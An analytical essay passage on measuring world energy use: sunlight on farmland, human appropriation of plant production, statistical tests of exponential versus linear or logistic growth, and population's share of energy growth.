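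A modern maize field therefore yields about 14 times as much food energy as a medieval grain field, though photosynthesis itself has hardly improved. According to Zhu and colleagues, breeders raised crops' potential yield mainly by making leaves cover the ground sooner and plants put more of their energy into grain. In the major cereals, the grain's share almost doubled over about fifty years, to around 60%. If grain made up 30% of a medieval crop, the whole plant stored about 0.06% of the year's sunlight, a fifth of what the Illinois soybeans stored. The rest of the gain came largely from fertiliser, irrigation and protection against disease.

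Livestock use up a further share before the food reaches people. They grazed 29 tonnes of dry plant matter for every tonne of meat, milk and other animal products in 1961, and 17 tonnes in 2005 (Krausmann, Erb and colleagues, 2013, *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century*).

Efficiency could still rise. *Feeding from the Sun* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports field trials at several sites where plants engineered to waste less energy on photorespiration yielded 13% to 69% more potatoes and 17% to 29% more rice. But even if every field on Earth matched the best American maize and then doubled its yield, more than 99% of the sunlight would still go uncaptured.

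### The sunlight on all farmland

The total is simply the area of farmland multiplied by the average sunlight:

4.8 × 10⁹ hectares × 10⁴ square metres per hectare × 180 watts per square metre ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁵ watts

That is 8,600 terawatts (TW), about 450 times the 19 TW of fuel and electricity in the standard statistics. Sagan's formula gives K = 0.99 for this figure, compared with 0.73 for fuel and electricity.

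Both inputs are roughly right. The Chicago notes, citing the World Bank, put farmland at 38% of the world's land, or about 5 billion hectares. They also use a figure of about 200 watts per square metre for sunlight, which would raise the total to 9,600 TW. The area is less certain than the sunlight because there is no agreed definition of pasture. Krausmann and colleagues give 5 to 6 billion hectares of farmland, depending on the definition. Matej, Weidinger and colleagues (2025), in *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020*, count 1.57 billion hectares of cropland and 4.71 billion of grazing land, which includes open woodland that official statistics leave out. Their total of 6.3 billion hectares implies about 11,300 TW, above Sagan's threshold. The extra 1.5 billion hectares, mostly sparse grazing, add about 2,700 TW, or some 140 times all the fuel and electricity people use.

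Clamons counts only the light that farm plants absorb for photosynthesis and gets a far lower total, 22 TW, but this is probably about six times too low. Crops, managed woods and grazing land fix 8 billion tonnes of carbon each year in this calculation. At 40 kilojoules per gram of carbon, the value Lenton and colleagues use, that stores about 320 EJ a year, or 10 TW. Clamons gives 1.7 TW, and the conversion may have missed that a glucose molecule has six carbon atoms. Correcting for this and keeping the essay's other assumptions, farm plants absorb about 130 TW. Those assumptions include an efficiency of 10%, which is close to the theoretical best. At the 3.2% efficiency of the Illinois soybeans, the figure would be about 400 TW. Both corrected figures are many times the world's fuel use, while Clamons's is roughly equal to it.

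A figure for 1700 is harder to find because few countries had anything like a farm census then. The History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE), a widely used reconstruction of past land use, combines censuses of cropland and pasture with population density, so its estimates for 1700 depend heavily on population. The land limit gives a rough estimate that also depends on population. About 600 million people using 43 GJ each needed 26 EJ a year. At 20 to 40 GJ per hectare, that took 0.65 to 1.3 billion hectares, including woodland for fuel.

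If farmland covered one billion hectares in 1700, a middle estimate, it received about 1,800 TW of sunlight, or K = 0.93. The total has since risen 4.8-fold, an average of 0.5% a year, with a doubling time of about 140 years. If the true area in 1700 was half or twice as large, the rate would be 0.7% or 0.3%. All three rates are far below the 1.5% a year at which the use of fuel and firewood together has grown since 1800.

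Adding fuel to this total makes almost no difference. In 1700 people used about 0.8 TW of food, feed and firewood. Today's fuel and electricity come to 19 TW, which is 0.2% of the sunlight on farmland, so the industrial revolution would be invisible on a chart of the combined total.

### Farmland levelled off while harvests kept rising

Cropland nearly doubled between 1910 and 2005, from 7 to 13 million square kilometres, but most of the growth came before 1961. Pellegrini and Fernández put cultivated land at 1.23 billion hectares in 1961 and 1.36 billion in 2014, a rise of 10%. Cultivated land more than doubled in Latin America and grew by more than half in Africa, but shrank by 18% in Europe and 12% in North America.

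Over the same 53 years, world crop production more than tripled, growing by about 2.1% a year. World energy use has grown about as fast since the 1960s. Nearly all of the increase in crop production came from higher yields. Farmers used nine times as much nitrogen fertiliser in 2014 as in 1961 and irrigated nearly twice as much land. *Read about spatial patterns of global land-use intensification in the 20th century* (2021), a research summary from BOKU, a university in Vienna, likewise describes more intensive land use as the most important driver of humanity's growing share of plant production between 1910 and 2010.

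Higher yields took more energy from outside the farm. The energy used in fuel, machinery and fertiliser for growing crops rose from about 5 EJ in 1961 to about 13 EJ in 2014, or 2.6% of the world's primary energy. Farmers got about three joules of crops for each joule of these inputs in the 1960s. The ratio fell until the early 1980s and has since risen to about four, partly because making nitrogen fertiliser now takes less energy. These ratios are much higher than the Austrian figure of less than one for the 1970s, but they cover only crops, whereas the Austrian figure covers all farming.

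Counting sunlight misses nearly all of this. Between 1961 and 2014, the sunlight counted on cropland rose by about a tenth, while the energy in the harvest tripled. Sunlight is therefore a poor guide to how people's energy supply has changed.

### Human appropriation of net primary production

A middle option counts what happens to plant growth. Net primary production (NPP) is the carbon that plants fix by photosynthesis less what they use themselves, and it is a good proxy for energy because the carbon in plants closely tracks their energy content. Human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) is the part of this growth that people take or prevent. Krausmann and colleagues define it as the sum of two parts:

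HANPP = harvest + (potential NPP − actual NPP)

The harvest includes crops, crop residues, timber, grass that livestock eat and plants that burn in fires people start. Potential NPP is what natural vegetation would produce on the same land, which researchers have to estimate with a computer model. The difference in brackets is the growth lost when people change the vegetation, for example by replacing a forest with a wheat field that stands bare for half the year. If a hectare could grow 6 tonnes of carbon a year as forest but grows 4 as cropland, and farmers remove 3, HANPP is 3 + (6 − 4) = 5 tonnes. The remaining tonne is available to wild animals and soil life.

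HANPP rose from 6.9 billion tonnes of carbon in 1910 to 14.8 billion in 2005, or from 13% to 25% of potential plant growth. Krausmann and colleagues allowed for errors in harvest data and in their assumptions about soil erosion and deforestation, and still found an increase of between 99% and 129%. Population grew almost fourfold over the same period, so HANPP per person fell from 3.9 to 2.3 tonnes. Most of that decline came after 1950.

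Higher yields explain most of the difference. In the first half of the century, people appropriated about 2.1 tonnes of carbon for each tonne they harvested, because cropland produced so much less plant matter than the vegetation it had replaced. By 2005 the figure was 1.6 tonnes. Fossil fuels also helped by replacing firewood and powering the tractors that replaced draft animals. In Austria, those animals had taken up 15% to 20% of farmland and plant harvests before 1950.

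Matej and colleagues more recently estimated HANPP at 11.7 billion tonnes for 2020, or 19% of potential growth. This doesn't mean that HANPP has fallen since 2005, because the methods differ. Krausmann and colleagues found that cropland in 2005 produced 1.6 billion tonnes less carbon than natural vegetation would have, while Matej and colleagues found that cropland in 2020 produced 0.9 billion tonnes more. This accounts for 2.5 billion of the 3.1 billion tonnes between the two totals. Estimates of potential growth also vary between models. Most are near 60 billion tonnes a year, but one is 78 billion.

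At 40 kilojoules per gram of carbon, HANPP was about 19 TW in 2005 on the older estimate and 15 TW in 2020 on the newer one, which is about as large as the world's use of fuel and electricity. In 1950 it was about four times as large as that use. The average person appropriated 3.7 tonnes of carbon that year, so 2.5 billion people appropriated about 9 billion tonnes, or 370 EJ, while the world used about 90 EJ of fuel, firewood and electricity.

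Adding HANPP to energy use roughly halves the postwar growth rate. Energy use rose from 90 EJ in 1950 to 449 EJ in 2000, or 3.2% a year, according to the Encyclopédie de l'énergie. With HANPP included, the total rose from about 460 EJ to about 1,040 EJ by the early 2000s, or 1.6% a year. The combined figure is rough because it counts firewood twice and includes plant growth that land use prevented.

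| What grew | Years | Average growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 1800–2025 | 3.3% | 21 years |
| Crop production | 1961–2014 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| Traded energy plus firewood | 1800–2025 | 1.5% | 46 years |
| Population | 1910–2005 | 1.4% | 50 years |
| HANPP | 1910–2005 | 0.8% | 86 years |
| Sunlight on farmland | 1700 to today | about 0.5% | about 140 years |
| Cultivated land | 1961–2014 | 0.2% | about 370 years |

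HANPP can't keep growing exponentially for long because it is a share of a nearly fixed total. Krausmann and colleagues projected that it would reach 27% to 29% of potential plant growth by 2050 if past trends continued. If the world also grew another 250 EJ of plants for energy each year, HANPP would reach 44%, and those plants would replace only about two-fifths of the fuel and electricity used today.

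### The case for counting sunlight, and the case against

The best argument for counting sunlight is that the standard account makes farming societies look as if they used almost no energy. Even with firewood included, the total for 1800 is less than 4% of today's. Yet those societies already controlled what grew on roughly a billion hectares, and a chart that shows a flat line before coal leaves this out.

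Energy statistics treat farming and solar power inconsistently, but counting the energy in crops would fix that without counting all the sunlight that falls on fields. If a farmer replaces a field of maize with solar panels, the same sunlight falls on the ground, but world energy use rises in the statistics. Most of the rise is a real gain in usable energy. Modern panels turn about 20% of sunlight into electricity, some 36 watts per square metre over the year, while the grain from a good maize field yields about 0.5 watts per square metre. The small remainder is an inconsistency, since the statistics leave out the energy in the maize.

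Statisticians count the electricity from a dam, not the energy of all the water that flows down the valley. Similarly, an account that counts the output of solar panels should count the harvest of a field, as accounts of social metabolism do.

The main argument against counting sunlight is that it falls on a field whether or not anyone farms it. Burning coal releases heat that people would not otherwise have, but clearing a forest adds no sunlight, and for most of history clearing reduced the amount that plants captured. Light also rarely limits plant growth. As Clamons points out, farms compete with wild plants for water, soil and nutrients. Farmers mainly decide which plants get those resources, and the harvest and HANPP both measure that better than sunlight does.

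People also can't redirect most of this energy. A tonne of coal can be shipped hundreds of kilometres and used to heat a house, smelt iron or drive a train. Even on a good maize field, more than 99.7% of the sunlight warms the soil and air, evaporates water or reflects back into the sky, and people can't send it to a mill or store it for the winter. Some of this sunlight still helps the crop, because evaporation cools the plants and carries nutrients up to their leaves. But if that counts as human use, it is hard to know where to stop counting. Much of the sunlight that drives the rain falls on the ocean, but rain waters most of the maize in Iowa, so the reviewer Jonathan Burbaum asks in a note to Clamons's essay whether the sunlight that drives the rain should count too.

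The same difficulty arises with foragers. Lenton and colleagues estimate that foraging societies had at most 0.2 people per square kilometre. At that density, even their low estimate of 2 million people at the start of farming implies 10 million square kilometres, or one billion hectares, as much land as the rough estimate for farming in 1700. If the sunlight on the land that feeds people counts as their energy use, then their energy use didn't grow at all in the more than 11,000 years from the start of farming to 1700. Restricting the count to managed land helps only a little, because foragers may have burned vegetation on purpose to hunt and to clear land.

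These objections rule out treating 8,600 TW as human energy use, but they don't weaken the case for counting food, feed and firewood, which people did harvest and use.

| What the account counts | Latest power | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Traded fuel and electricity | 19 TW (2025) | How much energy industry has to supply, and what replacing fossil fuels would take |
| Fuel, firewood, food and feed | 19 TW (2000) | How energy use per person compares between farming and industrial societies |
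| HANPP | 15 TW (2020) | How much plant growth people leave for other species, and how much more biomass they could take |
| Light absorbed by farm plants | about 130–400 TW | How much light photosynthesis on farms takes in |
| All sunlight on farmland | about 8,600 TW | How much of the Earth's sunlit surface people have turned to farming |

Counting all the sunlight that falls on farmland is useful in discussions of the Kardashev scale. The popular threshold for Type I is all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and farmland receives about 5% of it. But if sunlight on pasture counts as energy use, sunlight on cities, roads and hunting grounds would have to count too, and a planet could then reach Type I without generating any more usable power. Lenton and colleagues advise similar caution about counting plant production, because people, like other animals, live on energy that something else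 has already captured.

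## Testing whether the curve is exponential

World energy use has not grown by a constant percentage over the past two centuries. It grew by less than 1% a year in the early nineteenth century, by about 4.5% a year between 1950 and 1970, and by about 1.7% a year since 1980. Over the last sixty years, an exponential curve fits the annual totals closely, but a straight line fits equally well.

### How to run the test

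The first step is to plot energy use on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a straight line. A gentle bend is easy to miss by eye, so the next step is to calculate the average growth rate for separate periods. If growth is exponential, the rate should be roughly the same in every period, apart from short disturbances such as wars and recessions.

The third step is to fit competing types of curve to the same data. They differ in how the percentage growth rate changes as energy use (P) rises, and each becomes a straight line on a different kind of chart.

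| Shape | Percentage growth rate as P rises | Chart on which it is a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Stays the same | Logarithm of P against time |
| Linear | Falls in proportion to 1/P | P against time |
| Hyperbolic | Rises in proportion to P | 1/P against time |
| Logistic | Falls steadily, reaching zero at the ceiling | Growth rate against P |

The logistic row follows from the logistic equation, dP/dt = kP(1 − P/M), where P is energy use, M is its ceiling and k is the growth rate when P is near zero. Dividing by P gives a growth rate of k(1 − P/M), which falls to k/2 when energy use reaches half the ceiling.

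The fourth step is to compare how well the shapes fit. The most common measure is R², the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. R² is a weak test here because almost any smooth rising curve scores close to 1 on a series that mostly rises.

The last step is to check whether the errors, the gaps between the data points and the fitted curve, are independent. If they are and the curve has the right shape, points should fall above and below it in no regular pattern. Long runs of points on one side mean either that the shape is wrong or that disturbances last for years.

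A high R² does not rule out systematic departures from exponential growth. A straight line through the logarithms of the Encyclopédie de l'énergie's ten-yearly totals for 1850 to 2000, which include firewood, has a slope of 2.0% a year and an R² of 0.97. But energy use was 28% below the line in 1950 and 26% above it in 1980. All five points from 1920 to 1960 lie below the line, and all four from 1970 to 2000 lie above it.

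### Growth by period since 1800

The Encyclopédie's series ends in 2000, so the table below extends it to 2025 using the Energy Institute's total of 600 exajoules (EJ). Subtracting about 21 EJ of nuclear heat and adding 46 EJ of firewood, the Encyclopédie's figure for 2000, makes that total comparable with the series and gives about 625 EJ for 2025. The extension starts from the total in the Encyclopédie's own table, 387 EJ for 2000. The larger figure of 449 EJ for that year comes from the World Energy Council.

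| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Power added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1850 | 0.9% | 75 years | 0.005 TW |
| 1850–1900 | 1.6% | 42 years | 0.016 TW |
| 1900–1950 | 1.4% | 51 years | 0.03 TW |
| 1950–1960 | 4.4% | 16 years | 0.15 TW |
| 1960–1970 | 4.6% | 16 years | 0.25 TW |
| 1970–1980 | 2.9% | 24 years | 0.23 TW |
| 1980–1990 | 1.7% | 41 years | 0.17 TW |
| 1990–2000 | 1.2% | 58 years | 0.14 TW |
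| 2000–2025 | about 1.9% | 36 years | about 0.30 TW |
| 2025 alone | 1.7% | 41 years | 0.32 TW |

The doubling time has ranged from 16 to 75 years, so growth since 1800 was not exponential at a single rate. The boom after 1950 is too large to be an error in the data. If the true total for 1950 were 10% higher than the Encyclopédie's, growth over the next twenty years would still average about 3.9% a year.

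The last column tests for linear growth, which would add the same amount of power every year. The yearly addition fell by almost half between the 1960s and the 1990s and has since roughly doubled. Neither exponential nor linear growth fits the whole period since 1960.

The figure for 2000–2025 is less certain than the others because it combines two data series. The Encyclopédie notes that its consumption totals usually run 3% to 5% below world production. If its total for 2000 is 5% too low, growth since then has been 1.7% a year instead of 1.9%. Growth was slower in 2025 than in 2024, according to IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026).

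The pattern is the same in a series that counts food and animal feed as well as fuel. *An energy-based macroeconomic model validated by global historical series since 1820* (Bercegol and Benisty, 2020) finds growth of 1.0% a year for 1820–1850, 1.8% for 1870–1900, 1.6% for 1920–1950, 3.7% for 1950–1980 and 1.9% for 1980–2016. It describes this as exponential growth "at variable rates in different periods". That is a fair description, but almost any rising curve fits it, because it allows the growth rate to rise or fall from one period to the next.

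A single event can change the growth rate for a whole decade. Energy use in Eastern Europe (including the former Soviet Union, in the Encyclopédie's figures) fell by 27% in the 1990s after the end of communism. This reduced world growth to 1.2% a year, although energy use in the rest of the world grew by 2.0% a year.

### Good fits that made bad forecasts

The nineteenth-century data are the best evidence for hyperbolic growth. On a chart of 1/P against time, the Encyclopédie's totals for 1800 to 1900 lie within about 2% of a straight line. Extended forward, the line reaches zero in 1939, which would mean infinite energy use. Energy use departed from the line during the 1910s, and the total in 1940 was 1,833 million tonnes of oil equivalent. Part of the fit may come from how the series was built, since nineteenth-century firewood figures depend heavily on population estimates, and world population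 was growing roughly hyperbolically.

*Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) also plots 1/P, but for a different series, and finds hyperbolic growth up to about 1950, followed by a gradually falling growth rate. The table also shows the percentage rate falling since the 1960s, but the paper's result understates the post-war boom, when growth sped up sharply before it slowed.

By the end of the twentieth century, the logistic curve looked like the best fit. Between 1960 and 2000, the growth rate fell in every decade as energy use rose. A straight line through the four decades' growth rates, plotted against average energy use, reaches zero at about 420 EJ a year, which is the logistic curve's ceiling. In 2000, this test would have put world energy use within 10% of that ceiling, but energy use is now about 50% above it.

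Later logistic fits have also been unstable. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits one logistic curve to annual data from 1860 to 2017. It puts the midpoint, when energy use reaches half the ceiling, in 1997, give or take three years at 90% confidence. On this fit, energy use had reached 70% of the ceiling by 2017. The 2018 forecast of 13,386 million tonnes of oil equivalent implies a ceiling of roughly 19,000 million tonnes, or 800 EJ. *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (2024) does the same with data up to 2020 and puts the midpoint in 2005, give or take six years, with only 62% of the ceiling reached.

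Three more years of data moved the midpoint by eight years, well outside the first estimate's margin of error. The extra years included 2020, when the pandemic cut energy use, which should have made the ceiling look closer. Differences between the two data sets may explain some of the shift. The margins of error cover uncertainty in the curve's parameters, assuming the curve is logistic, but not the risk that it isn't. Both papers mention that the data might be better described by two or three smaller logistic curves in succession, each with its own ceiling, in which case the end of one curve would be little help in predicting the next.

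The case for steady exponential growth rests on long-run averages. Jarvis and Hewitt (2014), in *The "Business-As-Usual" growth of global primary energy use and carbon dioxide emissions*, estimate that energy use grew by an average of 2.4% a year between 1850 and 2010, with an uncertainty of 0.2 percentage points. *Energy returns and the long-run growth of global industrial society* describes the long-run rate as "somewhat conserved" at about 2.5%. On this view, growth rises and falls in decades-long waves around a stable trend, and the slowdown after 1970 was the downward half of a wave.

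Jarvis and Hewitt let the growth rate vary over time and found a cycle of about 60 years, with low points around 1870, 1930 and 1990 and high points around 1900 and 1960. They acknowledge that such a cycle could arise by chance in only 160 years of data. They reply that the growth rate also has shorter cycles of about 30, 15 and 12 years, whose lengths divide evenly into 60. This is suggestive, but their record covers fewer than three full cycles, and they estimated the early ones from the least reliable data.

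Their forecast tested the idea. They expected the next peak around 2020, with growth of 4.8% a year, and forecast energy use of 806 EJ that year, with a range of 537 to 1,159 EJ. The peak didn't arrive. Even in 2025, the world used only about 640 EJ with firewood included, or about 690 EJ if electricity is converted by the older substitution method. The true value for 2020 fell inside the forecast range, but the top of that range is more than twice the bottom, so a miss was unlikely.

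The fitted growth rate depends on the years chosen. Mullan and Haqq-Misra's exponential grows by 2.6% a year when fitted to 1850–2015 and by 2.0% when fitted to 1975–2015, and they call the second a more accurate fit. A true exponential would have the same rate over both periods. The rate also depends on the data series, since the Encyclopédie's totals grew by only 2.0% a year between 1850 and 2000.

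Their logistic curve, with its arbitrary ceiling of 63 TW and midpoint of 2050, also fitted the historical data adequately. They add that a constant growth rate may be adequate now but may not hold for centuries. Most of their forecasts nevertheless assume a constant rate, so those forecasts show what would happen if growth stayed exponential and are not evidence that it will.

### Gurovich's comparison of a line and an exponential

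The most detailed recent test is by Gurovich, who takes 60 annual totals of world energy use for 1965 to 2024 from Our World in Data and converts them to average power. Over that period, energy use rose from 4.95 TW to 20.16 TW. The paper compares three models: Kardashev's assumption of 1% growth a year, an exponential with a fitted growth rate, and a straight line.

The 1% model fits the data badly. At 1% a year, energy use would have grown from 4.95 TW to only 8.9 TW by 2024, less than half the actual figure. The model's sum of squared errors is more than a hundred times that of the straight line.

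The straight line rises by 0.244 TW a year and has an R² of 0.987. To fit the exponential, Gurovich uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which a computer draws many thousands of possible growth rates, favouring those that fit the data well. The rates centre on 2.01% a year, and 95% of them lie between 1.94% and 2.08%. The best exponential also has an R² of 0.987, so we can't use R² to choose between the line and the exponential.

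Gurovich then uses the Widely Applicable Information Criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well a model would predict new data of the same kind. A model can always fit past data better by becoming more flexible, but some of the extra closeness comes from matching accidents that won't recur. WAIC therefore rewards a model for giving the observed points a high probability and subtracts a penalty for flexibility:

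WAIC = −2 × (fit − penalty)

Here "fit" is the sum, over all the points, of the logarithm of the probability the model gives each one. A lower WAIC is better. The line and the exponential each have two adjustable numbers, a starting level and a growth rate, so their penalties are nearly equal and the comparison depends mainly on fit.

The line's WAIC is 5.5 lower than the exponential's, which slightly favors the line. But the standard error of this difference, which measures how much it could vary by chance, is about 18. A difference usually needs to be at least two standard errors, or about 36 here, to count as evidence for one model. This one is only 0.3 standard errors from zero, so the test gives no real reason to prefer either.

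Gurovich also finds a correlation of 0.35 between successive years' growth rates, called the autocorrelation, where zero would mean no relation. Years of fast growth tend to follow one another, as do years of slow growth. Tests at gaps of one to four years confirm that this pattern is unlikely to be chance.

Because of autocorrelation, sixty points contain less information than sixty independent measurements. If neighbouring points have an autocorrelation of ρ, n points are worth roughly n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. For the 59 yearly growth rates, a ρ of 0.35 leaves about 28. Gurovich says the gaps between the data and the fitted curves are even more strongly correlated, but doesn't give the figure. If ρ were 0.9 for these gaps, sixty points would be worth about three. The paper acknowledges that its range of 1.94% to 2.08% is therefore too narrow.

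Finally, Gurovich extrapolates both models until energy use reaches the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The exponential reaches it around the year 3547, about 1,500 years from now. One passage gives the wait as about 3,500 years, which seems to confuse it with the date. The straight line takes 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years, about 120,000 times the age of the universe. The two models fit the past equally well, but their forecasts of the wait differ by a factor of about a trillion.

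### What Gurovich's results do and don't rule out

The data rule out exponential growth at 1% a year and at the 3% to 4% a year that Kardashev quoted from Palmer Putnam as a projection for the next sixty years. Energy use would have reached 28 TW by 2024 at 3%, and about 50 TW at 4%. The data don't rule out exponential growth at 2%, which fits as well as the straight line. This result is much narrower than the "statistical falsification of exponential energy growth" claimed in the paper's title.

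The paper nevertheless calls observed growth "sub-exponential", meaning slower than any exponential, and says that no fixed rate describes it adequately. Both statements conflict with its own comparison. Gurovich dismisses the exponential as a long-term path on the grounds that waste heat and finite resources would eventually stop it. That argument about the future may well be right, but it is separate from the statistical test.

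The first and last values in the paper's data give better evidence of a slowdown than its model comparison does. Energy use grew from 4.95 TW in 1965 to 20.16 TW in 2024, an average of 2.4% a year, while the fitted rate is 2.01%. If growth had been steady, the two rates would be nearly equal. They differ because the fit minimises squared errors in watts. A 5% error in 2024 is four times as large in watts as a 5% error in 1965, so it counts about sixteen times as much when squared. The fitted rate therefore mostly reflects recent decades, when growth was slower.

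Other series support this reading. *Possible Material Outcomes of Solar Power Revolution* (2021) reports that primary energy use rose from 71,000 terawatt-hours in 1973 to 162,000 in 2017, or 1.9% a year. Starting in 1965 instead raises the average because it includes the last years of the post-war boom. But two end points and a fitted rate can't show whether the percentage rate is still falling or settled at about 2% after the 1970s. The table of growth by period is slight evidence that it settled, since growth has been faster since 2000 than it was in the 1990s.

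Gurovich offers three further arguments against exponential growth, and none is strong:

- Energy use fell in some years, such as 2009 and 2020, which a curve of constant positive growth can't reproduce. But a rising straight line can't reproduce them either, and nobody expects a trend line to pass through every point.
- The yearly changes in power don't follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), because large falls are more common than it predicts. But random disturbances around an exponential trend need not be normal. Under exponential growth the yearly changes in watts should also get larger over time, so lumping sixty years of them together would be misleading even if the model were true.
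- Successive years' growth rates are correlated, so energy use has a "memory". This rules out one simple model, in which each year's growth is an independent random draw around a fixed average. It doesn't rule out an exponential trend with recessions and booms that last for several years.

The paper also treats the straight line's enormous forecast as absurd. It concludes that no curve that fits the record gives a physically coherent date for reaching the Sun's output, and calls this "Kardashev's Conundrum". But a model that doesn't reach the Sun's output within the Sun's lifetime isn't contradictory. It predicts that humanity won't get there, as does any logistic curve with a modest ceiling.

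Gurovich proposes replacing power with power divided by the computing rate of the Bitcoin network. That rate rose by fourteen powers of ten between 2009 and 2024, while world energy use rose by about 30%. The new measure therefore tracks the efficiency and spread of Bitcoin mining, and is almost useless for studying how energy use grows.

### Which accounting method the data used

Gurovich says that the data use direct accounting, with no conversion of electricity to fuel. This is almost certainly a mistake. According to the dataset's notes on GitHub, Our World in Data reports primary energy for renewables by the substitution method, and its *Primary energy consumption* (2024) describes the measure the same way. *Primary energy consumption* (2025), which covers exactly the years Gurovich used, doesn't name a method, but Our World in Data has since confirmed that its energy data used substitution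 until August 2026.

The size of the total is further evidence of this. Gurovich's 20.16 TW for 2024 equals 636 EJ. The Energy Institute's current total for that year is 592 EJ, and strictly direct accounting, which also counts nuclear power by its electricity output, would lower it to about 570 EJ. Converting the Energy Institute's figures back to the substitution method gives about 640 EJ, very close to Gurovich's number. The IEA's figure of about 20 TW, which Gurovich cites as confirmation, matches only by coincidence because it includes firewood.

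Gurovich reports checking the conclusions under the substitution method, with a starting value of 7.66 TW in 1965, a slope of 0.312 TW a year and a growth rate of 1.85%. The starting value can't be right. The Encyclopédie's figures for 1960 and 1970 suggest that dams and reactors produced about 3.5 EJ of electricity in 1965. Converting that to equivalent fuel would add about 5 EJ, or less than 0.2 TW, but Gurovich's check adds 2.7 TW. The check may have applied a conversion to data that already included one, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

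The mistake changes the numbers more than the conclusions. With the Energy Institute's current method, average growth from 1965 to 2024 would be about 2.3% a year instead of 2.4%, because non-fossil electricity was a tiny share of the total in 1965 and is much larger now. The 1% rate would still fail, and the line and the exponential would probably still be hard to tell apart. But the published slope of 0.244 TW a year and rate of 2.01% are for energy use with converted electricity, so they aren't directly comparable with charts made since August 2026. Anyone can now repeat the test on the new series, which uses one method throughout.

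### Why sixty years can't settle the shape

Even with an R² of 0.987, the typical gap between the data and either curve is about 0.5 TW, or two years' growth. These gaps come from events whose effects last for years, such as the oil crises of the 1970s, the collapse of the Soviet economies and the financial crisis of 2008. A sixty-year series contains only a handful of such events, so if one had happened ten years earlier or later, a different curve might have fitted best.

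WAIC can't remove this problem, because it mainly measures how well a model predicts points like those it has already seen. Any smooth curve can easily predict energy use in 1994 from the years on either side. The dispute is about energy use in 2100 or 2500, and no statistic based on 1965–2024 data measures how well a curve predicts that far ahead. The nineteenth century's hyperbola and the twentieth century's logistic both fitted well for a time, then stopped fitting.

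More data will eventually distinguish the straight line from the exponential. Starting from 20.16 TW in 2024, the line gives 22.6 TW in 2034 and the exponential 24.7 TW, a gap about four times the typical error. For 2050, they give 26.5 TW and 34 TW. The Energy Institute's figures for 2025 imply an increase of 0.32 TW, almost exactly midway between the line's 0.24 TW and the roughly 0.38 TW expected from 2.01% growth on the same accounting basis.

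Telling an exponential from a logistic curve with a high ceiling will take much longer. Suppose energy use is 20 TW in 2025 and follows Mullan and Haqq-Misra's logistic, which has a ceiling of 63 TW. It then reaches 32 TW in 2050, while exponential growth at 2% a year gives 33 TW. This 4% difference is smaller than the 8% difference between accounting methods today. By 2100 the logistic reaches 52 TW and the exponential 90 TW, but by then energy use will already have started to level off or failed to.

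## Separating more people from more energy per person

World energy use grew about four-fold between 1965 and 2024, while world population grew 2.5-fold. Population growth therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the growth rate, and rising energy use per person for the other third. Between 1850 and 1990 the two contributed about equally, and between 1500 and 2000 population contributed about three-quarters. These shares are arithmetic and don't show how much energy the world would use today if fewer people had been born.

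### Splitting the growth rate

Total energy use, E, is the number of people, N, multiplied by the average energy use per person, e:

E = N × e

If population doubles and energy per person rises by half, energy use triples. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition:

ln(E₂ / E₁) = ln(N₂ / N₁) + ln(e₂ / e₁)

The yearly growth rate of energy use is the growth rate of population plus the growth rate of energy per person, where each rate is the logarithm of the ratio of the final value to the initial value, divided by the number of years. Population's share of the growth in energy use is the logarithm of the population ratio divided by the logarithm of the energy ratio.

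In Gurovich's data, energy use rose from 4.95 TW in 1965 to 20.16 TW in 2024, a factor of 4.07 (natural logarithm 1.40). Population rose from 3.3 to 8.2 billion, a factor of 2.48 (natural logarithm 0.91). Population accounts for 0.91 / 1.40, or 65%, of the growth in energy use on a logarithmic scale. Energy per person rose from 1.5 to 2.5 kilowatts and accounts for the other 35%. On average, population grew by 1.5% a year and energy per person by 0.8%.

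Energy per person depends in turn on how much people earn and how much energy the economy needs for each dollar. Chaurasia (2020), in *Population effects of increase in world energy use and CO2 emissions*, extends the formula to include both, with G standing for economic output:

E = N × (G / N) × (E / G)

The second factor is income per person and the third is energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output. These three factors are part of the Kaya identity, named after the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya. The full identity adds a fourth factor, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of energy. The logarithms of the three factors add up, as those of the two factors did before.

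Over the 75 years of the Energy Institute's record, world energy use grew six-fold and output 14-fold, while population rose from 2.5 to 8.2 billion.

| Factor | Change over 75 years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 3.3 times | 1.6% |
| Income per person | 4.3 times | 1.9% |
| Energy intensity | 0.43 times | −1.1% |
| Energy use | 6 times | 2.4% |

Rising incomes pushed energy use up more than population growth did, but falling energy intensity cancelled more than half of the effect of rising incomes. Energy per person grew by 0.8% a year, which is the difference between income growth and the fall in intensity, so a small change in either would have changed it a lot. If intensity had fallen by 1.6% a year instead of 1.1%, energy per person would have grown by only 0.3%. Better efficiency lowers intensity, and so does a shift from heavy industry to services.

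### The answer depends on the years

The physicist John Holdren estimated in 1991 that world energy use had risen nearly 20-fold since 1850. Between 1850 and 1990, population rose about four-fold, from 1.3 to 5.3 billion, and energy use per person rose almost five-fold, so population's share of the growth is a little under half. The Encyclopédie de l'énergie's totals rose about 17-fold over the same years, which puts population's share at almost exactly half.

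Population growth accounts for a larger share of the growth rate of energy use over a longer period. In Lenton and colleagues' figures, energy use, including food and animal feed, rose 30-fold between 1500 and 2000, from 20 to 600 exajoules (EJ). Population rose 13-fold, from 450 million to 6 billion, which accounts for 76% of the growth rate.

The table adds three other periods. The energy figures for 1900–2000 and 1990–2004 come from the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, and those for 1950–1970 come from the Encyclopédie.

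| Window | Energy use | Population | Energy per person | Population's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–2000 | 30 times | 13 times | 2.3 times | 76% |
| 1850–1990 | nearly 20 times | 4.1 times | almost 5 times | just under half |
| 1900–2000 | over 10 times | 3.8 times | over 2.6 times | under 60% |
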